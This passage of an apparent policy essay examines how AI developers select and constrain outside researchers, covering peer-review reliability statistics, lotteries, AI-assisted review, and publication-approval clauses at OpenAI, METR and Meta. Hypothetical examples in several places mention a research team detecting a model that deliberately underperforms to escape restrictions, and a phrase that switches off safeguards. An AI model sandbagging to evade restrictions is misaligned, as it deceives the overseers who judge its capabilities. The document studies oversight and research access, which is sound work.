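Harnad thought this language too dramatic, because the count of reversals only restates the correlation and ignores reviewers' comments, which the foundation's officers also read. These are fair objections to the word "reversal", but they don't change the correlation. One panel's average ratings predicted only 36% to 44% of the variation in the other's.

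In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the test on real decisions. They sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees without telling the reviewers which ones. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

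By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that its reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found much the same result (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random with the same acceptance rate. As before, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process.

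The choice of the very best papers was close to random. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its committees picked for talks or special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Any programme with many applicants and few places has to make the same sort of choice, so its selections may be similarly unreliable.

Committee leaders later saw both sets of reviews for papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other had been right. Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment may overstate the disagreement a little, since some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews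 looked more promising.

### Whether reviewers agree at all

In a 2018 simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to score 25 real applications, which produced 83 ratings. They estimated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation that reflects differences between proposals rather than between reviewers, at zero. The researchers told the University of Wisconsin–Madison in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that each reviewer was consistent, giving worse scores to applications with more weaknesses, but that three weaknesses might mean a good score from one reviewer and a poor score from another.

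Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why Pier's estimate of zero does not support some commentators' claim that grant review is a coin toss. NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so they came from roughly the top 18%. Reviewers find it harder to agree on the order of such similar applications, just as two people guessing heights will agree fairly well about which passers-by are tall but struggle to rank a basketball team. With so few ratings, an estimate can also be zero when the true reliability is higher, and the uncertainty range for Pier's estimate extended to 0.14. Among 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34.

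In an access programme, the higher figure applies when reviewers sort all the applications, and the lower one is a better guide when they choose among the finalists.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to disagree about. Reviewers responsible for a closer reading disagreed about 6% less.

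*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement among reviewers of a European fellowship scheme, which appears to contradict these findings. But reviewers can give nearly the same scores and still be poor at telling proposals apart. At Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers were typically about half a point from the average on a seven-point scale, the closest agreement of the four. Yet Dam's reliability was the lowest, because most of its applications received similar scores and half a point was enough to change their order. A developer that reports how often its reviewers agree should therefore also report how widely scores vary between proposals.

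### What calibration and discussion can do

Correcting each reviewer's scores for harshness or leniency, as the radio observatory NRAO does, is sensible but reduces disagreement only slightly. In Norway, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and removing every reviewer's harshness or leniency would have cut the average disagreement by about 1.5%. Cortes and Lawrence made a similar correction to the 2014 NeurIPS scores, and about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

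Discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) set up four mock panels and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, because each panel had settled on its own view. Four panels are a small sample, but the result supports NRAO's practice of collecting separate scores before anyone talks. It also suggests that a unanimous meeting is not strong evidence that the decision is right.

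### How many reviewers it takes

Adding reviewers helps, and a formula shows how much. Write ρ for the reliability of one reviewer's score. If a programme averages the scores of k reviewers, the reliability of the average is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, a fifth of the variation in scores comes from the quality of the proposals and four fifths from reviewers' errors and personal opinions. Averaging the reviewers' scores doesn't change the first part, but it divides the second by the number of reviewers. With three reviewers, 0.8 falls to 0.27, and the reliability becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.27), or 0.43.

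Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show how to convert this number into an error rate. They assume each proposal has a true quality and estimate the share of selected proposals that are not among the best. For NIH, which funded about 18% of applications after roughly three reviews each, that share is about 40%. In the least reliable case they examined, with two reviewers per proposal and 5% of applicants selected, it is 75%.

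The table applies their method to a programme that accepts one applicant in five. It uses a reliability of 0.2, near the bottom of the Norwegian range, and shows the NIH figure of 0.34 for comparison.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability if ρ = 0.34 | Reliability if ρ = 0.2 | Accepted proposals not truly in the best fifth, if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 52% |
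| 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 26% |

Choosing at random would give 80% in the last column. A programme with two or three staff reviewers therefore does much better than chance, but about half of its awards go to the wrong applicants. These are minimum error rates, because the method assumes that reviewers' scores measure the right thing on average.

For API credits, the errors are tolerable because most happen near the cut-off, where a slightly weaker project gets $1,000 and a slightly better one does not. Using sixteen reviewers per application would be impractical. A programme with 2,000 applications a month would need 32,000 reviews, which at 15 minutes each would occupy about 50 full-time staff. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that an NIH simulation found four reviewers to be ideal, which even NIH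 thought difficult to achieve across the agency. A programme can reduce the work by starting with two reviewers and sending only the close calls to several more.

Unreliable panel scores also affect people who already have access. None of the access programmes listed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) offers long-term access that renews automatically. A team that wants to follow a model's behaviour for three years may have to be reviewed again at each renewal, and a good project could lose its access halfway through because it was assigned different reviewers. Reviewers of a renewal should check whether the team did what it promised, which is easier to judge than merit, and should not reconsider the original decision.

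The formula assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Employees of the same developer have often worked on the same problems and share ideas about what matters, so three of them may give a proposal similar scores and all be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would agree perfectly but make worthless choices. Including one outsider on a panel might lower the measured agreement but improve the decision.

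### Do good scores predict good research?

Agreement between reviewers is only useful if their scores help predict how a project will turn out. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Better scores were associated with better results, even after they accounted for the applicant's publications, past grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant with a score ten points worse was 19% less likely to lead to a high-impact paper.

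Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, but kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. Within that group, the scores barely separated the more productive projects from the less productive. The restriction was reasonable because NIH was often rejecting applications with similar scores at the time.

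The two analyses can both be right, because a weak trend over a wide range of scores can be real and still be useless for choosing between two strong applications. The NeurIPS data fit this reading. Cortes and Lawrence found no relationship between reviewers' scores and later citations among 414 papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one among 680 rejected papers they traced. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

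Agreement figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the top ones. But when most applications fail, reviewers will often agree to reject one by chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, each committee rejected about 85% of the papers the other rejected, compared with the 77% expected if the committees had chosen at random.

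None of these studies shows what the rejected grant applicants would have achieved with the money, and citations are a poor measure of an access programme's success. If the deception team read thousands of raw chains of thought and found nothing alarming, its report might attract few citations and still be important to a regulator. A developer that wanted to test whether its reviewers' scores predict success would have to choose its own measure, such as whether a project led to a change in a safeguard or found a flaw the company had missed.

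### Unusual ideas and unknown applicants

Random error hurts every applicant to some extent, but some features of the process put particular kinds of proposal at a disadvantage. Most panels rank proposals by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that this penalises novelty, because new ideas are less likely to please every reviewer. On a scale of 1 to 5, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7 and ranks below a safe one with three 4s, even though the first might be the only application that two good reviewers were excited about.

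An access programme could let one enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal approved even if the others find it odd, provided that nobody has raised a security concern. Disagreement over merit may be a sign that an idea is new, but when reviewers disagree about risk, at least one of them believes there is a danger, and the programme needs to find out whether they are right.

Reviewers also react to who is applying. Carnes and Pier summarise an analysis of 739 NIH critiques from one university, which found that women seeking to renew grants received worse scores than men with similar records, even though reviewers used words such as "outstanding" more often for the women's applications. The quality of the science does not easily explain this pattern, though a single university may not be typical.

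The obvious response is to hide names. In 2018 the Hubble Space Telescope's programme adopted dual-anonymous review, in which reviewers and applicants do not know each other's identities. Applicants must describe their work without revealing who they are. In the first round, proposals led by women succeeded slightly more often than those led by men, after many years in which the reverse had been true. One round is weak evidence that anonymity caused the reversal, because the applicants and panels also change from year to year.

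Hiding applicants' names does not reduce ordinary disagreement between reviewers. NeurIPS hid authors' names in 2021, and its committees still chose different papers half the time. Hiding names does suit a first reading of applications for credits, where Anthropic's emphasis on credentials may deny unknown researchers a fair hearing. For deeper access, names can stay hidden only while reviewers judge the science.

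### Lotteries

If panels can recognise weak proposals but cannot rank strong ones, a funder could use a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a quality line and a random draw decides among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016) argue for this in *Research Funding*, citing evidence that NIH panels cannot predict which of their best applications will be the most productive. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used such a draw for its Explorer Grants since 2013.

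A draw among proposals above a quality line saves panels the time they spend separating proposals of similar quality, and an applicant's fame does not affect the result of the draw. It will not improve the average quality of the winners if reviewers can rank those proposals even slightly better than chance, and the NIH evidence leaves open whether they can. The quality line is also noisy because the same reviewers set it, and an applicant just below it has as much reason to complain as before.

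A lottery suits credits well because they are scarce, applications are numerous and a poor choice does little damage. Requests for raw chains of thought usually do not need one, since the developer can approve every proposal that meets the standard. This is also easier for reviewers, who do not have to rank the proposals that pass. Where a developer limits how many outsiders get deep access, a draw among vetted teams would at least prevent it from quietly favouring its friends, if someone outside the company ran the draw.

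A lottery also lets a programme learn what access achieved by following both winners and losers, because only chance separates the two groups. The same comparison does not work after ordinary selection, because the winners differed from the losers from the start.

### Review by fellow applicants

Observatories have also tried having applicants review one another's proposals. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, requires a member of most applicant teams to rank ten competing proposals. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of proposals, and each proposal gets about ten reviewers. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, the combined reliability is 0.71 for ten reviewers, compared with 0.43 for three staff reviewers.

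Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals. Organisers can reduce the problem by assigning them proposals that don't compete directly with their own and by checking for rankings that differ greatly from everyone else's. Reviewers may also borrow ideas. This matters more in AI safety than in astronomy, because a good safety test can be copied in a week, whereas a rival astronomy team would still need time on the telescope.

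Having applicants review each other's proposals could work for a credit programme with thousands of short applications, and it would give unknown researchers a say in what counts as a good question. It would be reckless for helpful-only models, because anyone could apply just to read other teams' plans for getting dangerous information out of a model and to learn who was about to get access to one.

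### AI-assisted review

Language models could read every application many times at little cost, so they appeal to a developer that cannot find enough reviewers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a careful approach in which a model scores each proposal on several criteria, explains the scores and marks points that need attention, and a human panel makes the decision. An independent auditor can check that the agency ran the evaluation it claims to have run, while the model and the scoring instructions remain confidential. Such an audit would help an applicant who suspected that the company had secretly changed a score, but it would not show that the score was right.

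The formula is misleading here. Asking the same model for 16 scores will produce a very stable average, but the scores share the model's blind spots, so they are not independent opinions. Applicants will also learn what the model scores highly. The choice of reviewer also raises a conflict of interest that human panels mostly avoid. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, and its three AI reviewers ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Any access panel would be making decisions about those companies, among others.

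AI review looks more promising for checking whether requests follow rules. *ReLEAF* (2026) is a system that lets researchers ask to run code on data they are not allowed to see. Its designers first required every request to pass an AI review, but replaced this with an optional chatbot, partly because people found it hard to see why the AI had reached its verdict. The chatbot checks requests against criteria such as a ten-minute limit on running time and a ban on releasing information about individuals. It also answers questions about its judgment and can help researchers repair their code.

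A developer could offer applicants the same kind of help. Before any human reads the deception team's proposal, a chatbot could flag that the token estimate does not add up or that the team has not named who will hold the passwords. This would remove some of the errors that waste reviewers' time, and the team could ignore bad advice.

### When a wrong approval costs more than a missed project

Grant panels can treat funding a weak project and rejecting a strong one as roughly equal mistakes, since either way some money goes to a slightly worse project. With a helpful-only model, approving a dangerous applicant may do far more harm than turning away a good one. If one bad approval does as much harm as 50 good projects do good, a developer should approve an application only if the chance that it is bad is below one in 51, or about 2%. An average of three merit scores is too imprecise to show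 that the chance is that low.

The voting rule matters more than the number of reviewers. For example, three reviewers might each notice 70% of dangerous applications and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, independently of one another. If two objections are needed to stop an application, the panel lets through about 22% of the dangerous ones and stops 3% of the safe ones. If one objection is enough, it lets through fewer than 3% of the dangerous ones but stops 27% of the safe ones. The one-objection rule is needlessly harsh for requests for credits but better for access to a helpful-only model, particularly if an objection leads to questions for the applicant and a closer look by a specialist before anyone refuses the request.

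Real reviewers may be much worse than this at noticing danger. NeurIPS lets reviewers flag papers for a separate ethics review, and in the 2021 experiment one committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists, though chance alone would have produced less than one on average. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the low overlap to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag.

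A developer should therefore have people with security training check for misuse, rather than rely on a merit panel, and give them a list of specific questions, such as who will hold the passwords. Reviewers are more likely to agree on the answers to these questions than on whether an application "raises concerns".

When a team requests raw chains of thought from a model that is already on sale, rejecting a good team is a worse mistake than accepting an unsuitable one. An unsuitable reader could leak trade secrets but is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and a good team that the panel rejects cannot get the records elsewhere. The developer should therefore set a low quality threshold, give borderline proposals extra reviewers and let rejected teams reapply soon with different reviewers.

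Developers could measure how reliable their reviewers are by copying the NeurIPS experiment and sending a random tenth of credit applications to a second, separate pair of reviewers. This would add about 10% to the work, and a programme with 2,000 applications a month would have 200 comparisons after one month. Requests for deep access are too few for a sample to be very informative. A tenth of 30 requests a year is only three, so the developer would have to review every request twice. Even then, it would need several years to match the 166 papers in the first NeurIPS experiment.

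## Research that may embarrass the developer

Reviewers who make random mistakes reject research that would reflect well on a model as often as research that would reflect badly on it. A developer that judges research on its own products may also make mistakes that favour itself. It may face a delayed release and questions from regulators if the deception team finds that its model underperforms on purpose to escape restrictions, but it gains a reassuring report signed by outsiders if the team finds nothing.

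The developer can protect itself from embarrassing research without rejecting a proposal. It chooses the topics it will support, scores the applications, decides how much access to give, and often reads the report before anyone else does. The earlier it intervenes, the less outsiders can see, because researchers whose report is suppressed still know what they found, while a study that was never proposed has no findings.

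### Before the research starts

A call for proposals from OpenAI (2026) shows how a developer chooses topics and scores applications when the findings could embarrass it. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange supports outside studies of how AI affects workers, companies and households. Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved data on how people use its products. OpenAI issued the call on 8 June, set a 5 July deadline for three-page proposals, and promised decisions by 31 July.

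Several of OpenAI's ten priority questions could produce unwelcome answers, including which occupations are losing work, who is not benefiting from AI, and whether AI concentrates markets. OpenAI also said it would consider other questions. But the first of its seven criteria is relevance to its own economists' priority questions, and OpenAI does not say how much each criterion counts. Another criterion is feasibility within data, privacy and legal limits, which OpenAI knows much better than the applicants do. A reviewer who disliked a project could mark it down for feasibility, and the applicants would have little basis for arguing.

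OpenAI has named the 14 individuals and teams it selected, but it has not published the number of applicants or the subjects of the proposals it rejected.

Companies in other industries have influenced research at every stage, often starting with the choice of topics and questions, according to *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026). A research network funded by Coca-Cola and other food companies drew criticism for emphasising exercise over diet as the answer to obesity. Even if every study of exercise were sound, the public would still learn too little about sugar. Heiss and Freiling also describe an analysis of research on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect and nearly all independent ones found harm.

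Researchers also avoid some topics without being told to. People who test AI models told Longpre and colleagues that they moved towards milder problems, such as harmless attacks on text instead of provocative images, because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence is informal and leaves out anyone who gave up on the subject.

A developer that approves a project can still narrow it. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review its safety testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. METR reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk, that improved the tests or added new ones, and that would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. An earlier version of these guidelines had also covered ways to reduce the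 danger. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The limits had a practical purpose, since advice that takes six months to follow is useless shortly before a release. They also kept the most awkward question out of the review. METR states the limits clearly, but a reader who knows only that outsiders reviewed the safety tests could easily assume that the reviewers had endorsed the release.

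### How selection distorts the results

An invented example shows how much a biased choice of projects can matter even when every study is honest. Suppose researchers propose 2,000 studies, each testing whether a model has a particular flaw, and half of the suspected flaws are real. The studies report 80% of the real flaws and wrongly report 10% of those that do not exist.

The developer's reviewer has inside knowledge, perhaps from internal tests or customer complaints, and approves 25% of the studies of real flaws and 75% of the others. The table shows the results and what the refused studies would have found.

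| | All studies | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of real flaws | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Studies of flaws that do not exist | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Real flaws reported (80%) | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| False reports (10%) | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Studies reporting a flaw | 900 of 2,000 | 275 of 1,000 | 625 of 1,000 |
| Share reporting a flaw | 45% | 27.5% | 62.5% |

Someone who reads only the approved studies sees that 27.5% of them found a flaw, but the figure would have been 45% if all the studies had run. The approved studies find 200 of the 1,000 real flaws, whereas the same number chosen at random would have found about 400. Checking the methods would not reveal the problem, because the researchers made no mistake.

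The refusals carry information too. Before the review, each suspected flaw had a 50% chance of being real. Among refused proposals the chance is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

If a reviewer tends to refuse studies of flaws the developer already knows about, an outsider who knew this and saw the list of refusals would have good reason to look into those flaws first. The refusals reveal inside knowledge whatever the reviewer's motive. A reviewer might refuse a study because engineers are already fixing the flaw, which is a reasonable use of scarce staff time, but the published results would be skewed in the same way as if the aim were to avoid embarrassment.

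A milder bias has a smaller effect. If the reviewer approved 40% of the studies of real flaws and 60% of the others, 38% of the approved studies would report a flaw, and 60% of the refused studies would have concerned real flaws.

Real developers refuse proposals mostly for ordinary reasons, such as weak methods or too many applicants, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of a real flaw. Suppose nine refusals in ten have nothing to do with whether the flaw is real, and one in ten follows the pattern in the table. The chance that a refused proposal concerns a real flaw is then 52.5%, hardly better than a guess. Outsiders would therefore learn little from a count of refusals alone. They would need to know the subject of each proposal, the reason for refusing it, and ideally whether independent reviewers thought it was good.

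### Approval before publication

Publication review is a developer's right to read, redact or approve a researcher's report before release. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, its outside testers may publish their research for noncommercial purposes, but only if they submit it first and OpenAI approves it in writing.

They must also leave out confidential information, which OpenAI defines broadly. It includes everything that an unreleased model produces, any work a tester creates by using one, and the terms of the contract. Suppose the deception team finds that an unreleased model deliberately underperformed on 12% of its tasks. The team could not publish that figure without permission, even though nobody could use it to work out how OpenAI built the model. The definition also covers individual snapshots of a model, so the result could stay confidential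 after the launch if OpenAI had changed the model after the test.

Another, more generous excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic results obtained from the publicly available version of a model. Two years is a long wait for a finding about a model, since customers may have stopped using it by then. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for it.

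METR had to submit the report on its gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval and made one material edit afterwards, which did not change its conclusions. OpenAI had asked METR to remove a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, because the company treats the contents of its drafts as confidential.

The edit was small, but it affected a criticism of OpenAI. METR had made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. The other asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to count as "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them. The deleted comparison was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had responded to this recommendation. The review did not stop METR from publishing its criticism or describing the edit, but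 readers still cannot tell what the comparison would have added.

The Economic Research Exchange has a softer version of the same rule. Researchers remain independent in study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last purpose is the most troubling, because a company can nearly always argue that a bad result needs more context.

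Reports about OpenAI's own economists make that concern more serious. A WIRED investigation found that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites WIRED's sources as saying that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 and later joined METR, wrote in a farewell message that the team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources and concern employees, over whom a company has more control than it has over outside researchers. But the Exchange's outside researchers work with the same team.

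METR negotiated better terms for its 2026 industry-wide risk report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but notes that any company could leave the project, without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its information. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have kept itself out of the report, with the same effect as a refused study in the table.

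| Arrangement | What the company can do | Stated grounds | Deadline for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts with testers | Approve or refuse publication | Confidentiality and accuracy, described outside the contract excerpts | None in the excerpts |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | Review publication through an agreed path | Accuracy, privacy, law and "appropriate context" | Not published |
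| METR's 2026 industry report | Withhold non-public information, or leave silently before approving its use | Unclear | Unclear |

### What drug trials show about such contracts

Medical researchers have worked under publication clauses for decades. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement, approved by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers.

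The 86% figure counts company vetoes together with rights to review and comment. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the wording of many protocols was too ambiguous. They cite an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Both samples are old, and practice may have changed.

Readers of the published trials rarely learned about these agreements. Of the journal articles on 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 did not mention the agreements. In another 25, the authors implied they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained restrictions.

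The data do not show how often companies used their rights. Researchers published 60% of company-sponsored trials and 60% of academic-sponsored trials that had some help from industry. A company can have a right to object but seldom use it, or use it to change an article's wording without stopping publication. The more useful lesson for AI is about disclosing contract terms. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts, because the contracts make their own terms confidential and a tester could not otherwise have quoted them.

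### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of outsiders studying a company with its permission comes from social media. In 2020, Meta let academics investigate how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and selected 15 colleagues. There was no open competition. Stroud and Tucker recruited from the members of Social Science One, an earlier attempt to share Facebook's data, whose founders had recommended the two as leaders, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

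The academics had strong formal protections. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that Meta could reject a study design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics.

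The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, the team studied 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, giving some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first and leaving the rest with the usual algorithm. Over three months, those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

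The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was not a model for future work because it had "independence by permission". He explained where that permission mattered in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

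Meta limited what the academics could study. They could switch off an existing feature or ask people to deactivate their accounts, but Meta would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation, as some wanted to do. Meta also limited access to the raw data, which its own staff held. The academics could check the code and watch analyses run on a shared screen, but would have had to become temporary employees to handle the data themselves.

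One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that the company could have provided network data and that another team on the project was using some. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He could not tell whether Meta had withheld the data or there had been a misunderstanding.

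Meta also influenced the order of publication. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended publishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to find large effects, and early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to place in leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner did not claim to know which reason was decisive.

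Meta executive Nick Clegg said the results added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do little to cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and *Science* objected too. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

Andrew Guess of Princeton, lead author on two of the papers, called the project "a successful model" for producing credible evidence while protecting privacy. Tucker said in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) that the findings showed the great value of making platforms share data. Both have an interest in the project's reputation, but Wagner agrees that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, sides with Wagner but still considers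 such large collaborations a necessary step for social science.

The two sides therefore disagree less about these papers than about what should come next. Later events strengthened Wagner's case. Heiss and Freiling note that Facebook changed its algorithm significantly during the study, which may have reduced polarising content, and that the researchers acknowledged this could have affected their results. The academics had publicly registered their plans in advance, controlled their own text and admitted an observer, but none of this gave them control over the product they were measuring.

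A developer might change a model's safeguards for good reasons while the deception team is studying it. Unless the team's agreement requires the developer to report such changes, the team could publish an accurate measurement of something other than what it thought it was studying.

### The developer's case

Companies have good reasons to read a report before the public does. The first is accuracy, since outsiders working with an unfamiliar system can misread it. The general problem came up in the gpt-oss review, where an early version of a biology test overestimated what models could do. METR had asked for extra checks on that test, and OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. An outside team that published the first scores would have raised a false alarm in good faith.

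Developers also need time to repair flaws. If the deception team discovered a phrase that reliably switched off a model's safeguards, publishing it the same day would help attackers more than users. Computer security researchers usually keep such details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, and Longpre and colleagues propose the same duty for AI researchers.

A third reason is that deep access can expose trade secrets, which Charnock and colleagues count among its risks. If a company could not remove trade secrets from a report, it would probably refuse access, and the public would learn less. OpenAI also says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results.

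A fourth argument is that openness puts a company at an unfair disadvantage. When a developer lets critics in, newspapers report its flaws, while a competitor that admits nobody appears to have none. If companies are punished for every disclosure, they will disclose less. Heiss and Freiling point out that YouTube and TikTok have been more restrictive than Meta, which received most of the criticism for its election studies.

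These arguments justify letting the developer read a report before publication, correct its errors and briefly delay some details, but not an unlimited right to withhold approval. A correction or a published reply can fix a factual error, and a trade secret can be removed while keeping the conclusion it supports. The fairness argument is the hardest to answer, and it is a reason to impose the same rules on every large developer.

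### Has a developer refused a proposal to avoid embarrassment?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer refusing a research proposal because the results might embarrass it. The closest cases are account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues describe how Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the account of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist whose tests showed that the generator reproduced copyrighted images. Southen was using an ordinary paid account, so there was no proposal to refuse. Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withhold most details to protect the researchers.

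Anthropic excluded research on Claude from its NAIRR pledge, but this is also not a clear case of a developer rejecting a proposal to avoid embarrassment. The exclusion ruled out a whole category of studies in advance, possibly to avoid appearing to sponsor research on itself. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is not a clear case either, because it concerned how much access Apollo got after OpenAI had invited it.

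This lack of cases is weak evidence that such refusals do not happen, because outsiders would probably not see them if they did. Longpre and colleagues found that some applicants to access programmes never receive an answer, which they suggest is partly because of a backlog and few staff to clear it. An applicant who hears nothing therefore cannot tell whether the developer is censoring the research or is behind on reviewing applications.

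Researchers who are refused access have little incentive to publicise it. They may want to apply again, and complaining could look like resentment over a weak proposal. Others who expect a refusal may not apply. Companies can nearly always give a legitimate reason for refusing, because any study of a closed model raises some question of security, cost or confidentiality.

The Meta project shows how hard it is to establish a motive for refusing access. Wagner had access to meetings, emails and drafts for three years and still could not decide whether the refusal of network data was deliberate. An applicant rejected in a two-line email has far less evidence. Safeguards therefore work better if they do not depend on proving a reviewer's motive.

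### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to limit the grounds on which a developer can remove material. A contract could let researchers publish by default and let the company object only to listed items, such as personal data, security details that would help an attacker, and trade secrets. Meta accepted a short list of grounds for rejecting study designs, and the Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a similar list for embedded assessors' reports. The contract should define confidential information by its content. OpenAI's definition instead covers everything that comes from an unreleased model, whether or not it reveals a secret.

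Researchers should also be free to report that the company removed something and to explain how the removal affects their conclusions. METR did this in a footnote about its gpt-oss edit, which nobody outside the two organisations would otherwise have known about.

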